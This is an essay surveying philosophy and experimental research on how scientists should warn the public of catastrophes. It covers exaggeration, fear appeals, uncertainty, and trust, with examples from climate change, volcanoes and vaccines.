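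Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's reasoning before attacking it. John thinks that laypeople learn from scientists in two steps. They assume that scientific institutions work well enough that only claims meeting scientific standards reach the public, and they accept that such claims deserve belief. Neither step requires the individual speaker to be sincere. On this view, a spokesperson who privately doubts a panel's conclusion should still report it, and a scientist who believes an unreviewed result should often keep quiet about it.

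John argues against transparency on the grounds that many people have a false picture of how science works. They may think, for instance, that good scientists are never dogmatic, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters before there is enough evidence for it. When such people see how scientists really work, they may lose trust that was justified. His main example is "Climategate", the 2009 publication of private emails among climate scientists, one of which mentioned a trick to "hide the decline". According to Moore, the emails looked bad but revealed nothing like fraud.

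John accepts that scientists should normally report their uncertainty, but he thinks they may depart from this when the strict truth would not get across a claim that the audience would do well to believe. A falsely precise climate forecast might "well-lead" people, his term for the opposite of misleading them. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking the flock. The villagers correctly conclude that the sheep are in danger and save them.

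John limits this permission by forbidding "wishful speaking", which means promoting poorly established claims for some practical or political purpose. His rule would not have excused Sagan for calling human extinction "a real possibility" in *Parade*, because the evidence for it was so thin. Many warnings of unprecedented catastrophes also rest on thin evidence. The argument fits climate change, where the central claims have strong support, much better than it fits a danger that scientists have only begun to study.

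The shepherd's lie is also less helpful than it looks, because it makes the villagers overestimate a real danger. They might leave their own flocks unguarded to fight a pack that does not exist. When people are warned of a possible catastrophe, they usually most need to know how much danger there is.

Moore was reminded of a 1961 survey in which about 90% of American doctors said they would not tell patients they had cancer. He points out that well-leading works only if the audience does not know about it and already trusts the speaker, which makes it a poor remedy for Climategate, where many people were suspicious to begin with. He also thinks John overlooks that, in practice, people judge experts by relying on others they trust to look more closely. For example, a committee of the British Parliament carried out one of eight investigations into the emails. In the 1980s and 1990s, the activist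 group ACT UP did this for many people affected by AIDS, learning enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. Such intermediaries need the caveats even if most of the public does not, which is a good reason to publish them somewhere, as Schneider advised.

Figdor, a philosopher and former news journalist, doubts that people reject science because they have a false picture of it. People now have many competing sources of information and may prefer another one, in which case openness is a way for scientists to win them back. She also argues that the shepherd breaks John's own rule. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as mere tools, and the shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs that way. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, instead argues that expert authorities have strong duties of honesty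 and openness because they hold positions of public trust.

In *Glass Hospitals*, Almassi (2025) agrees with John that transparency is a poor general rule, but he does not want experts to lie or deceive. One of his examples is Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted research linked vaccines to autism. Raising Wakefield's claims with an unworried parent wastes the appointment and may make the claims seem respectable, but refusing to discuss them with a frightened parent leaves the fear in place. Almassi wants doctors to judge which doubts matter to the person in front of them. This seems the right way to treat caveats in a warning too, as long as the speaker chooses them to inform the audience and not to steer it.

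### How sure is sure enough?

A scientist who warns the public has to decide that the evidence is strong enough for a warning. Philosophers call the chance of getting such a decision wrong inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this risk brings moral judgements into science itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

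One reply is that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it has that value, so the same problem arises. But someone can be 10% confident of an eruption without accepting any further hypothesis about that 10%. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her argument is about the form in which they must report. If a volcano has only green, amber and red alerts, somebody must decide where amber begins, and a volcanologist whose estimate falls near the line must decide which mistake would be worse.

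In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas also argues that scientists cannot keep values out of their reasoning. She allows values to help settle how much evidence is enough, given the harm that errors would do, but not to replace evidence, as they would if a scientist accepted a claim because it would be good for people to believe it.

Suppose a disaster has probability *p*, a needless warning does harm *F*, and failing to give a warning that would have prevented the disaster does harm *M*. A warning is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 1% if failing to warn is 99 times as bad. In the second case, a volcanologist should warn a town even if she thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing will happen. She can honestly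 tell residents that probably nothing will happen this year and that they should prepare anyway.

The argument does not justify changing the 10%. Suppose another town has decided to evacuate if the chance of an eruption exceeds 5%. By the same formula, its residents consider a missed eruption 19 times as bad as a needless evacuation. The volcanologist thinks the chance is 2%, but she says 10% because lives are at stake, and the town evacuates. The residents had already taken those lives into account when they set their threshold, so the lives have been counted twice. Evacuating at 2% makes sense only for people who consider a missed eruption more than 49 times as bad as a needless evacuation, and she has imposed that view on the residents without telling them.

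### Exaggerating for the public's own good

The main moral objection to benevolent exaggeration is that it takes a choice away from the people entitled to make it. In *An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers*, Schroeder compares scientists to clinicians, who should help patients make informed decisions. A doctor who gets a patient to agree to surgery by doubling the stated risk of a disease has in effect made the decision for the patient.

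The best argument for exaggeration is that it could serve the audience's own values when people misread probabilities. If they hear "10%" as "no", saying "30%" might lead them to do what they would have chosen had they understood. But the inflated number also misleads insurers, engineers and officials who would have read the true one correctly. The speaker has to guess how much everyone else discounts what she says, and people will discount more once they expect experts to inflate their figures. She could first try explaining the true figure in a way people understand, such as by comparing it with a risk they already insure against.

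Exaggeration also damages public trust in other scientists. Slater and Scholfield argue that this trust is a collective good and that even honest scientists can damage it. In their example, one researcher skilfully publicises the benefits of red wine while rivals publicise its harms, and the public concludes that scientists cannot make up their minds. Someone who exaggerates gets attention for her own cause, but researchers in every other field lose trust too, as Schneider feared when he criticised Sagan.

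Leaving out caveats would do further damage if the public found out. In a commentary for *The American Journal of Bioethics*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond accepts that playing down uncertainty can spur the public to act, but sees a risk to experts' trustworthiness if they turn out to be wrong. According to Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), trust begins to erode when people merely suspect that someone is withholding information "for their own good".

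If nobody ever finds out, this last objection disappears, and so does most of the objection about shared trust. Secrecy might even help scientists' reputation. *Lying increases trust in science* reports that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, and concludes that lying is currently the best way to increase trust. The paper treats this as a problem and proposes to solve it by teaching the public that science is fallible.

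Exaggeration about frequent events is hard to hide. If the volcanologist says 50% every year while believing 10%, five quiet years in a row have a 59% chance by her real estimate but only a 3% chance by her public one. Exaggeration about human extinction is much harder to detect, because surviving a century does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 30% risk, and nobody would be left to check if extinction happened. So scientists are least likely to be caught exaggerating about extinction, where the stakes and the temptation to exaggerate are greatest.

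The objection about choice holds even if nobody gets caught. The residents of the second town left their homes because of a false number, whether or not they ever learn that it was false. Almassi borrows a test from the philosopher Annette Baier, who holds that trust is morally corrupt to the extent that it depends on something that would destroy it if the trusting person knew. Trust can fail this test even if the secret is never discovered. A surprise party passes, because the guest would not trust the hosts any less afterwards. A shepherd with seconds to raise the alarm might pass too, if the villagers would thank him on learning that there was only one wolf. Scientists who warn of a catastrophe usually have years to explain the real odds, so they can rarely claim, as the shepherd could, that they had no time.

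Secret exaggeration also stops other people from correcting the speaker. Moore points out that outsiders who demand explanations sometimes improve expert knowledge, as the AIDS activists did. A scientist who hides her real estimate loses that check. If she misread her instruments and her private estimate of 2% is too high, nobody else can tell her, because they have seen only the exaggerated figure.

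## What frightening messages do to an audience

Anyone who exaggerates a danger for the public's own good assumes that a more frightening message will get people to do more about it. Schneider assumed something similar when he told *Discover* that scientists have to offer scary scenarios to win broad support. Psychologists have tested the idea since the early 1950s by studying fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* gives their usual form: do what we recommend, or something very bad will happen to you. Most of the experiments concern personal risks such as smoking, driving and disease, which the person in danger can usually do something to reduce. Individuals can seldom reduce the danger from nuclear war or climate change.

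### Fighting the danger or fighting the fear

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students one of three illustrated talks on dental hygiene, and the most frightening talk changed their habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: people stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message and playing down the threat. Some psychologists concluded that fear makes a message more persuasive up to a point and then less so. Others thought that more fear is always more persuasive.

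Kim Witte, a communication researcher, explained in 1992 how fear could have either effect. Her theory, the extended parallel process model, builds on Howard Leventhal's idea that people deal with a danger and with their fear of it in separate ways. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, Witte's model also brought the emotion of fear back into the theory of fear appeals.

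Suppose the volcanologist's warning reaches a man who lives below the volcano. He first judges the threat, meaning how bad an eruption would be and how likely it is to hit him. If either seems small, he loses interest, and advice about evacuation routes makes no difference. If both seem large, he becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, meaning whether leaving would save him and whether he is able to leave.

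A man with a car and a sister in the next valley will answer yes to both questions and start packing, which Witte called danger control. A man with no car, no money and a sick mother will answer no. He is just as frightened, but he sees no way to escape the volcano, so he tries to calm himself. Witte called this fear control. He turns off the radio, tells himself that the mountain has been quiet for a century, or decides that volcanologists always exaggerate.

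The model implies that a scarier warning gives people who can leave another reason to go, but gives people who can't leave another reason to disbelieve it. If this is right, a scientist who exaggerates the danger to people who can't act on the warning makes things worse, even if nobody discovers the exaggeration.

### What the meta-analyses found

In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many experiments on fear appeals. According to the summary in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, frightening messages made threats seem more severe and changed behaviour, at least when people believed they could protect themselves. Witte and Allen found no sign that strong fear was less effective than moderate fear.

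*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis of frightening messages, combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

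The effect size *d* is easier to picture as the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this chance is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For *d* = 0.29 it is about 58%, compared with 50% for a message with no effect. The table gives the same calculation for some of the groups of experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues compared.

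| Experiments | Samples | *d* | Chance that the more frightened group's member scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message included a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Message had no such statement | 154 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Recommended action done once | 82 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Recommended action repeated | 166 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Stressed severity and personal risk | 78 | 0.39 | 61% |
| Stressed severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 56% |
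| Topic was the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 57% |

Warnings of global catastrophe mostly resemble the types of message that had weaker effects. They describe something extremely severe, often with a low or unknown probability, and the remedy usually takes years of effort. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (interval −0.08 to 0.42).

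Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level of fear with the middle one in 21 samples where experimenters had used at least three levels. The difference was −0.05, so making a moderately frightening message very frightening did not make it more persuasive on average. The interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, which means a modest gain or a modest loss is possible. Still, the result weakens the case for exaggeration. An accurate account of a large nuclear war is already frightening, and there is no good evidence that exaggerating it would persuade more people.

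Frightening people is also much easier than changing what they do. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the messages raised fear by *d* = 1.00, more than three times their average effect on the outcomes they were meant to change. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* pooled 13 road safety experiments and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and feeling fear. The correlation between seeing one and driving more safely was only 0.03, which is not statistically different from zero.

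### Does fear backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work under nearly all conditions and that nobody has identified a condition in which they backfire. The second conclusion is about averages. The individual results varied widely, and about 85% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce. In an experiment Leventhal and Watts published in 1966, smokers who received the frightening message were much less likely to follow its advice (*d* = −1.57), while non-smokers hardly changed. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study in which pictures of sick children, intended to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

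Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok objected in 2013 that most of the experiments could not test Witte's theory, because a proper test has to vary threat and efficacy separately and then measure what people do. They found only six studies that did this. In those studies, threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok, Ruiter and others have since argued that frightening messages set off defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

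The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they classified the experiments differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message *included* a statement about efficacy. A message without one can still reach people who feel able to act, since most adults know where to get a vaccination and have heard that giving up smoking is good for them. The average effect of 0.21 for these messages therefore includes some people who already had a sense of efficacy. Where experimenters made people feel unable to act, the effect could disappear. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, threatening antismoking messages had almost no effect on smokers' intentions when efficacy was low (*d* = −0.01, 277 people) and a large effect when it was high (*d* = 0.81, 278 people).

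Most research on frightening messages doesn't measure whether people act on them. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved people's attention to information, their attitudes and, to a lesser extent, their intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared a frightening flipchart about tetanus with another version and found no difference in vaccination.

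### From one's own lungs to the whole planet

A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of cancer, but someone who gives up flying or writes to a senator about nuclear weapons changes the risk of a global catastrophe by an amount too small to notice. For nearly everyone who hears a warning about such a catastrophe, the recommended action would offer hardly any personal protection. Under Witte's extended parallel process model, people who feel threatened but doubt they can protect themselves tend to deny the threat or avoid thinking about it. The model therefore predicts a good deal of denial and avoidance in response to these warnings, unless people judge efficacy by what they could achieve together.

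Few of the older experiments on frightening messages bear on warnings about catastrophic risks. A 1965 experiment by Powell compared threats to the listener, to the listener's family and to the nation. The threat to the family improved attitudes (*d* = 0.84), the threat to the listener worsened them (−0.52), and the threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). But each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so the results could easily be due to chance. Far more experiments have tested warnings about climate change than about any other global danger, although researchers have begun to test warnings about AI.

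In 2009, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported two British studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention and made the problem seem important, but they tended to leave people feeling unable to do anything about it. Images linked to everyday life engaged people more. People's reports of how an image makes them feel do not show what they will do afterwards, but these reports match what Witte's model would predict.

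Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire warnings can also fail by threatening people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. Many people hold this belief deeply, they argued, and can protect it by denying the coming catastrophe. In the first of their two experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, they measured the political attitudes, scepticism about warming and just-world beliefs of 97 undergraduates. The students then read an article about the dire consequences of warming, which either ended with possible solutions or offered none. Among students with a strong belief in a just world, the article with solutions reduced scepticism and the one without solutions increased it.

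Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people online unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences implying that the world is fair, and the rest got sentences implying that it is not. After watching alarming videos about climate change, the first group was more sceptical than the second.

These experiments were very small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29, a researcher needs about 190 people in each of two groups, and the second experiment had about 22 in each. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, called the original studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people. The 2011 result should count as an interesting hypothesis. Even if it is correct, it is not evidence against frightening messages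 in general, because both articles were dire and only the one that offered no way out increased scepticism.

### What gloomy climate messages change

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, and a control group read a passage from a literary text. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for nine policies, and willingness to share a post about the benefits of eating less meat and dairy. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out particular combinations of digits, and a real tree was planted for each page they completed.

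Of the 11 messages, the gloomy one increased sharing of the post the most, by 12.1%. It even worked on many people who doubted that climate change was real. This fits the older finding that fear attracts attention. Sharing a post takes little effort, but it may be exactly what a scientist who wants news coverage needs.

Fear has much less effect on belief and worry. In the 63-country study, the message that strengthened belief most made climate change feel closer to home, and it raised belief by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Average belief was already 85.7, which left little room to rise. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested two messages on 10,527 people. One said that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. The first corrected many people's mistaken ideas of what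 scientists think (*d* = 0.47) but barely increased worry (*d* = 0.05), and adding the claim about a crisis gave no further benefit.

Both messages in the 27-country test had a larger effect on people who had not heard them before. A warning might therefore change beliefs more when the danger is unfamiliar, as nuclear winter was in 1983. But the test suggests that the news itself would produce that change, and that an alarming label would add little.

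Gloom also failed to build much support for policies. The most effective message in the 63 countries asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future, and it raised support by 2.6 points. The gloomy message reduced support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate. This is the best evidence that a dire warning can backfire, and it concerns the people a campaign most needs to win over. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, found similarly small effects when they tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the strategies shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points.

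The gloomy message in the 63-country study also reduced tree planting. Vlasceanu and her colleagues suggest that after reading about an overwhelming problem, people may feel that planting a few trees is futile. That would be fear control in Witte's sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Three other messages also reduced tree planting, including the letter to the child and an invitation to work together, neither of which is gloomy. All four were among the messages that took longest to get through, which may have left people with less patience for screening digits. Some of the losses remained after the researchers adjusted for time. The safest conclusion is that the gloomy message did not make people work harder for the climate, and that nobody yet knows why they worked less.

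None of the other ten messages increased tree planting either, at least before the adjustment for time, and none of the ten strategies that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations. So frightening messages are not the only ones that fail to increase actions that take effort or money, and the failure may have more to do with reading one short text on a screen.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured real donations and real letters to members of Congress, which the researchers delivered. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure and sacred raised donations by about 7% of the maximum gift. An appeal to patriotism raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which would take the share of people writing from 41% to about 47%. Only a quarter of the participants responded to a follow-up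 two weeks later, too few to tell whether any of the effects lasted.

The most consistently effective message in that study told people about successful climate campaigns and the happiness they could get from joining in. It increased public advocacy, such as sharing a video or committing to join a march, by 10 points, and political advocacy by 6. A message that paired the threat of climate change with its injustice and possible solutions did less well, although the simplest version of Witte's theory predicts that combining threat with efficacy works best. The two messages differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fear, but it suggests that efficacy can work without much fear. In follow-up studies, Goldwert and colleagues found that the first message worked mainly by making people feel more able to bring about change, though the promise of good feelings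 also contributed. *Problem-oriented or solution-oriented?* (2026) similarly reports that climate stories focused on solutions did more for people's intentions than stories focused on problems.

Together, the experiments show that frightening messages are good at getting people to notice a danger and tell others about it. They have a small effect on attitudes and intentions, mostly where people can protect themselves. When the danger is global and familiar, they add almost nothing to belief or worry and can reduce policy support among doubters, and no experiment here shows that gloom alone leads people to make sacrifices.

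If people act because they believe action will work, scientists have less practical reason to exaggerate a threat, but they may be tempted to exaggerate the remedy instead. Climate campaigners can point to laws that passed after people organised, as the message in the American study did. In 1983 Sagan could offer cuts in nuclear arsenals as a remedy, and governments knew how to make them. A scientist warning of a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent cannot offer one. If she tells the public that their letters will fix it, she misleads them just as she would by overstating the odds of disaster.

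## What happens to trust when scientists state their uncertainty

Schneider told *Discover* that scientists who want broad public support have to say little about their doubts. Many other scientists, doctors and journalists also assume that admitting doubt puts an audience off. Residents who hear the volcanologist admit how little she knows might trust her less, or they might trust her as much as before but see less reason to leave town.

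A scientist can express her uncertainty in several ways, and audiences react differently to each. She can give a numerical range ("somewhere between one in fifteen and one in five") or add a verbal hedge ("there is some uncertainty about this"). She can also report a disagreement ("some of my colleagues put the chance lower") or admit that nobody can know a particular thing, such as which way the wind will carry volcanic ash.

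### Ranges and vague hedges

In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read that the true number lay between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, or that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". All then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

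The researchers ran three more experiments and pooled the results. The table shows how much each kind of uncertainty statement reduced trust, as *d*, compared with giving the figure alone. The number in brackets is the chance that a reader who saw the figure alone had more trust than a reader who saw it with uncertainty.

| Form of doubt | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
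| Numerical range | −0.15 (54%) | −0.03 (51%) |
| Verbal hedge | −0.55 (65%) | −0.21 (56%) |

Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because people who had never thought of an unemployment figure as an estimate should rely on it a little less after learning that it is one. But the hedge "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust more than three times as much as the range did, and it gave readers less information. Readers could see from the range that the figure was right to within about 5%, but the hedge left them to guess the size of the error, and they guessed that it was large.

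Wording had smaller effects too. In the third experiment, readers trusted a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 about as much with a range of 17,000 to 215,000 as without one. They trusted it less when they saw only the range, or the central figure followed by "±99,000". Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice that it expressed uncertainty, so it did not make the report more honest.

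The team also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, surveying 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment. Some had read that the rate was 3.9%, and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, more than 10,000 people in 12 countries took part. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the figures but did not change trust in the source. Describing the uncertainty vaguely lowered trust in the figures more, and in one of the paper's two studies it also lowered trust in the source.

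These experiments concern numbers that statistical offices publish every month. No comparable data exist for nuclear winter, so an audience might reasonably ask how a scientist arrived at her range.

### Disagreement and things nobody can know

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty presented. Most of the harm to credibility and belief came from disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence, and they concluded that disagreement never helped a message. They also found that giving ranges or probabilities did no harm.

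Their table contains an exception to each rule. In experiments on chemical hazards from 1995, a range raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Many of the experiments were also very small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found effects close to zero. Admitting incomplete knowledge raised credibility slightly (*d* = 0.09), while disagreement had a slight negative effect (*d* = −0.12). The effect of numerical uncertainty was also negative.

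Disagreement among scientists, unlike the other forms of doubt, is evidence against the claim. If three of a region's ten volcanologists think the danger is negligible, residents should take that into account, and it is not a failure of communication if they become less convinced. They are misled when a reporter gives one dissenter as much time as the hundred who agree. The volcanologist can prevent this by saying how many are on each side.

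A scientist would gain little by hiding dissent among experts. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments, found that telling people about a consensus changed their idea of what scientists think (*g* = 0.55, a measure of effect size similar to *d*) far more than it changed their own beliefs (*g* = 0.12). A warning that implies agreement is also false when experts are divided, as they are over the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

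*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of admitting that something is unknowable. A representative sample of 1,174 Americans read scientists' predictions of sea-level rise. One group saw only the most likely figure, another also saw the worst case, and a third saw both the best and the worst cases, "as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet". Giving both the best and worst cases increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their predictions. Adding only the worst case did not, which counts against using frightening scenarios to win support.

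Some participants also read that storm surges would add damage that nobody could predict. Springer Nature Communities' *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* explains that this admission undid the benefit of the range. Howe suggested to Stanford News (2019) that scientists might highlight the uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with the rest.

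That advice would leave out the caveat about storm surges, which is dangerous because surges can only make the flooding worse. Howe and her colleagues measured whether people trusted the scientists, but an engineer who trusts the scientists can still build a sea wall too low if the caveat is missing.

### Doubters, believers and later corrections

On average, stating uncertainty seems to make almost no difference to trust in the person who states it. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no effect, and 23 of those studies had individually found none. But most of the studies used invented communicators, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to a scientist they already know and like or dislike.

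An average effect of zero can also occur when some people's trust rises and other people's falls. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes American research in which between 25 and 49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty or competence, while between 8 and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found one reason for such differences. In the larger of two experiments, 1,001 Americans first said whether they believed extreme weather had become more common since 1900, then read either that hurricanes had become more frequent or that they had not. Half of the messages included a statement of uncertainty and the reason for it.

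When the message did not state any uncertainty, people trusted it more the better it fitted what they already believed. Stating uncertainty nearly removed this effect, raising trust among people who disagreed with the message and lowering it among people who agreed. An experiment on vaccine safety with 601 people showed the same overall pattern. So a scientist warning a sceptical public may gain trust by stating her doubts, but lose some among people who were already convinced.

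More trust did not lead to more agreement, though. People who read that hurricanes had become more frequent were somewhat less likely to believe it if the message admitted uncertainty, whatever they had thought beforehand. This included people who were already convinced, even though they had rated the uncertain message as less trustworthy.

The benefit of stating uncertainty may come later, when the evidence changes. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux and colleagues (2022) had people read a government announcement that gave a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness either as a single figure or as a range with an explanation. Participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than the announcement had implied. According to the summary in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, trust in the government's representative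 generally fell, but less among people who had been told about the uncertainty at the start.

In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found similar protection in an experiment in which 800 people read a health authority's statement that a vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. In both experiments the officials had been too reassuring. Officials who have been too alarming are in a different position, because people have already gone to the trouble of taking precautions because of the mistake.

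### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to combine the convenience of words with the precision of numbers by using a fixed vocabulary in its reports. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. As Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) explains, words spare scientists from claiming more precision than they have.

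Readers and scientists can attach different probabilities to the same word. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each term expressed. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when people had the definitions in front of them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found that laypeople interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intends.

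Readers tend to put "very likely" at 65 to 75%. Someone who reads it as 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the panel is wrong, at least three times the doubt the panel meant to express. Some of this underestimation would appear even if readers' mistakes were random, because someone who should say 95% has much more room to err downwards than upwards.

The same pull makes unlikely events seem more likely than they are. Some viewers may relax when the volcanologist says "unlikely," but the average viewer probably overestimates the risk, and the volcanologist can't know which mistake a given viewer will make.

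In the 24-country study, people who saw a numerical range next to each term gave answers closer to the panel's meaning and distinguished the terms better. In advice to the panel, Budescu (2016) recommended putting the numbers in the sentence and letting authors narrow them when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%-75%)". In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that few organisations have tested their uncertainty terms, and developed ways to base the definitions on how people understand the words.

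Vocabularies of this kind are little help in describing the rarest catastrophes. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a disaster with a chance of one in 200 gets the same label as one with a chance of one in a billion. If both would kill the same number of people, the expected death toll of the first is five million times higher.

### Informing instead of persuading

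In 2020 Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman, Sander van der Linden, Theresa Marteau and David Spiegelhalter published five rules for communicating evidence in *Nature*. They told experts to inform people rather than persuade them, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people about misinformation before it reaches them.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested the rules together. Three of the five people who wrote the rules were on the team, but the team registered its hypotheses in advance. The researchers rewrote persuasive official messages to follow the rules. The new versions gave drawbacks as well as benefits, so they were what psychologists call two-sided messages. Kerr and colleagues cite a solid body of earlier research in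 which people found two-sided messages more trustworthy than one-sided ones.

In the first experiment, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read either a balanced or a one-sided text about COVID-19 vaccines. The two groups trusted what they read about equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. In the second, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power plant. Those who read the balanced text trusted the information and its authors slightly more (*d* = 0.17 and 0.20), and the gain came from people who had started out neutral or hostile. But those who read the one-sided text supported the plant significantly more, even though they trusted the text less.

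Without a group that read nothing, nobody can tell whether the official text persuaded people or the balanced one dissuaded them. Either way, the result shows that honesty can make a message less persuasive without reducing trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports a similar loss of persuasion in parallel trials in Norway and the United States. People who learned how uncertain the evidence was were less likely to say that they would wear glasses to protect against COVID-19 during a surge. That is a sensible response to weak evidence, and the evidence about unprecedented catastrophes is nearly always weak.

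The rule against persuading fits some subjects better than others. A patient weighing a vaccine's benefits against its side effects is making a personal choice, and a doctor can lay out both sides and stop. A volcanologist who sees magma rising wants people to leave, and it would be odd for her to hide that. Kerr and colleagues accept that one message could contain both everything the rules require and an open recommendation. That seems a better model for a warning, since residents can then judge the evidence and the advice separately.

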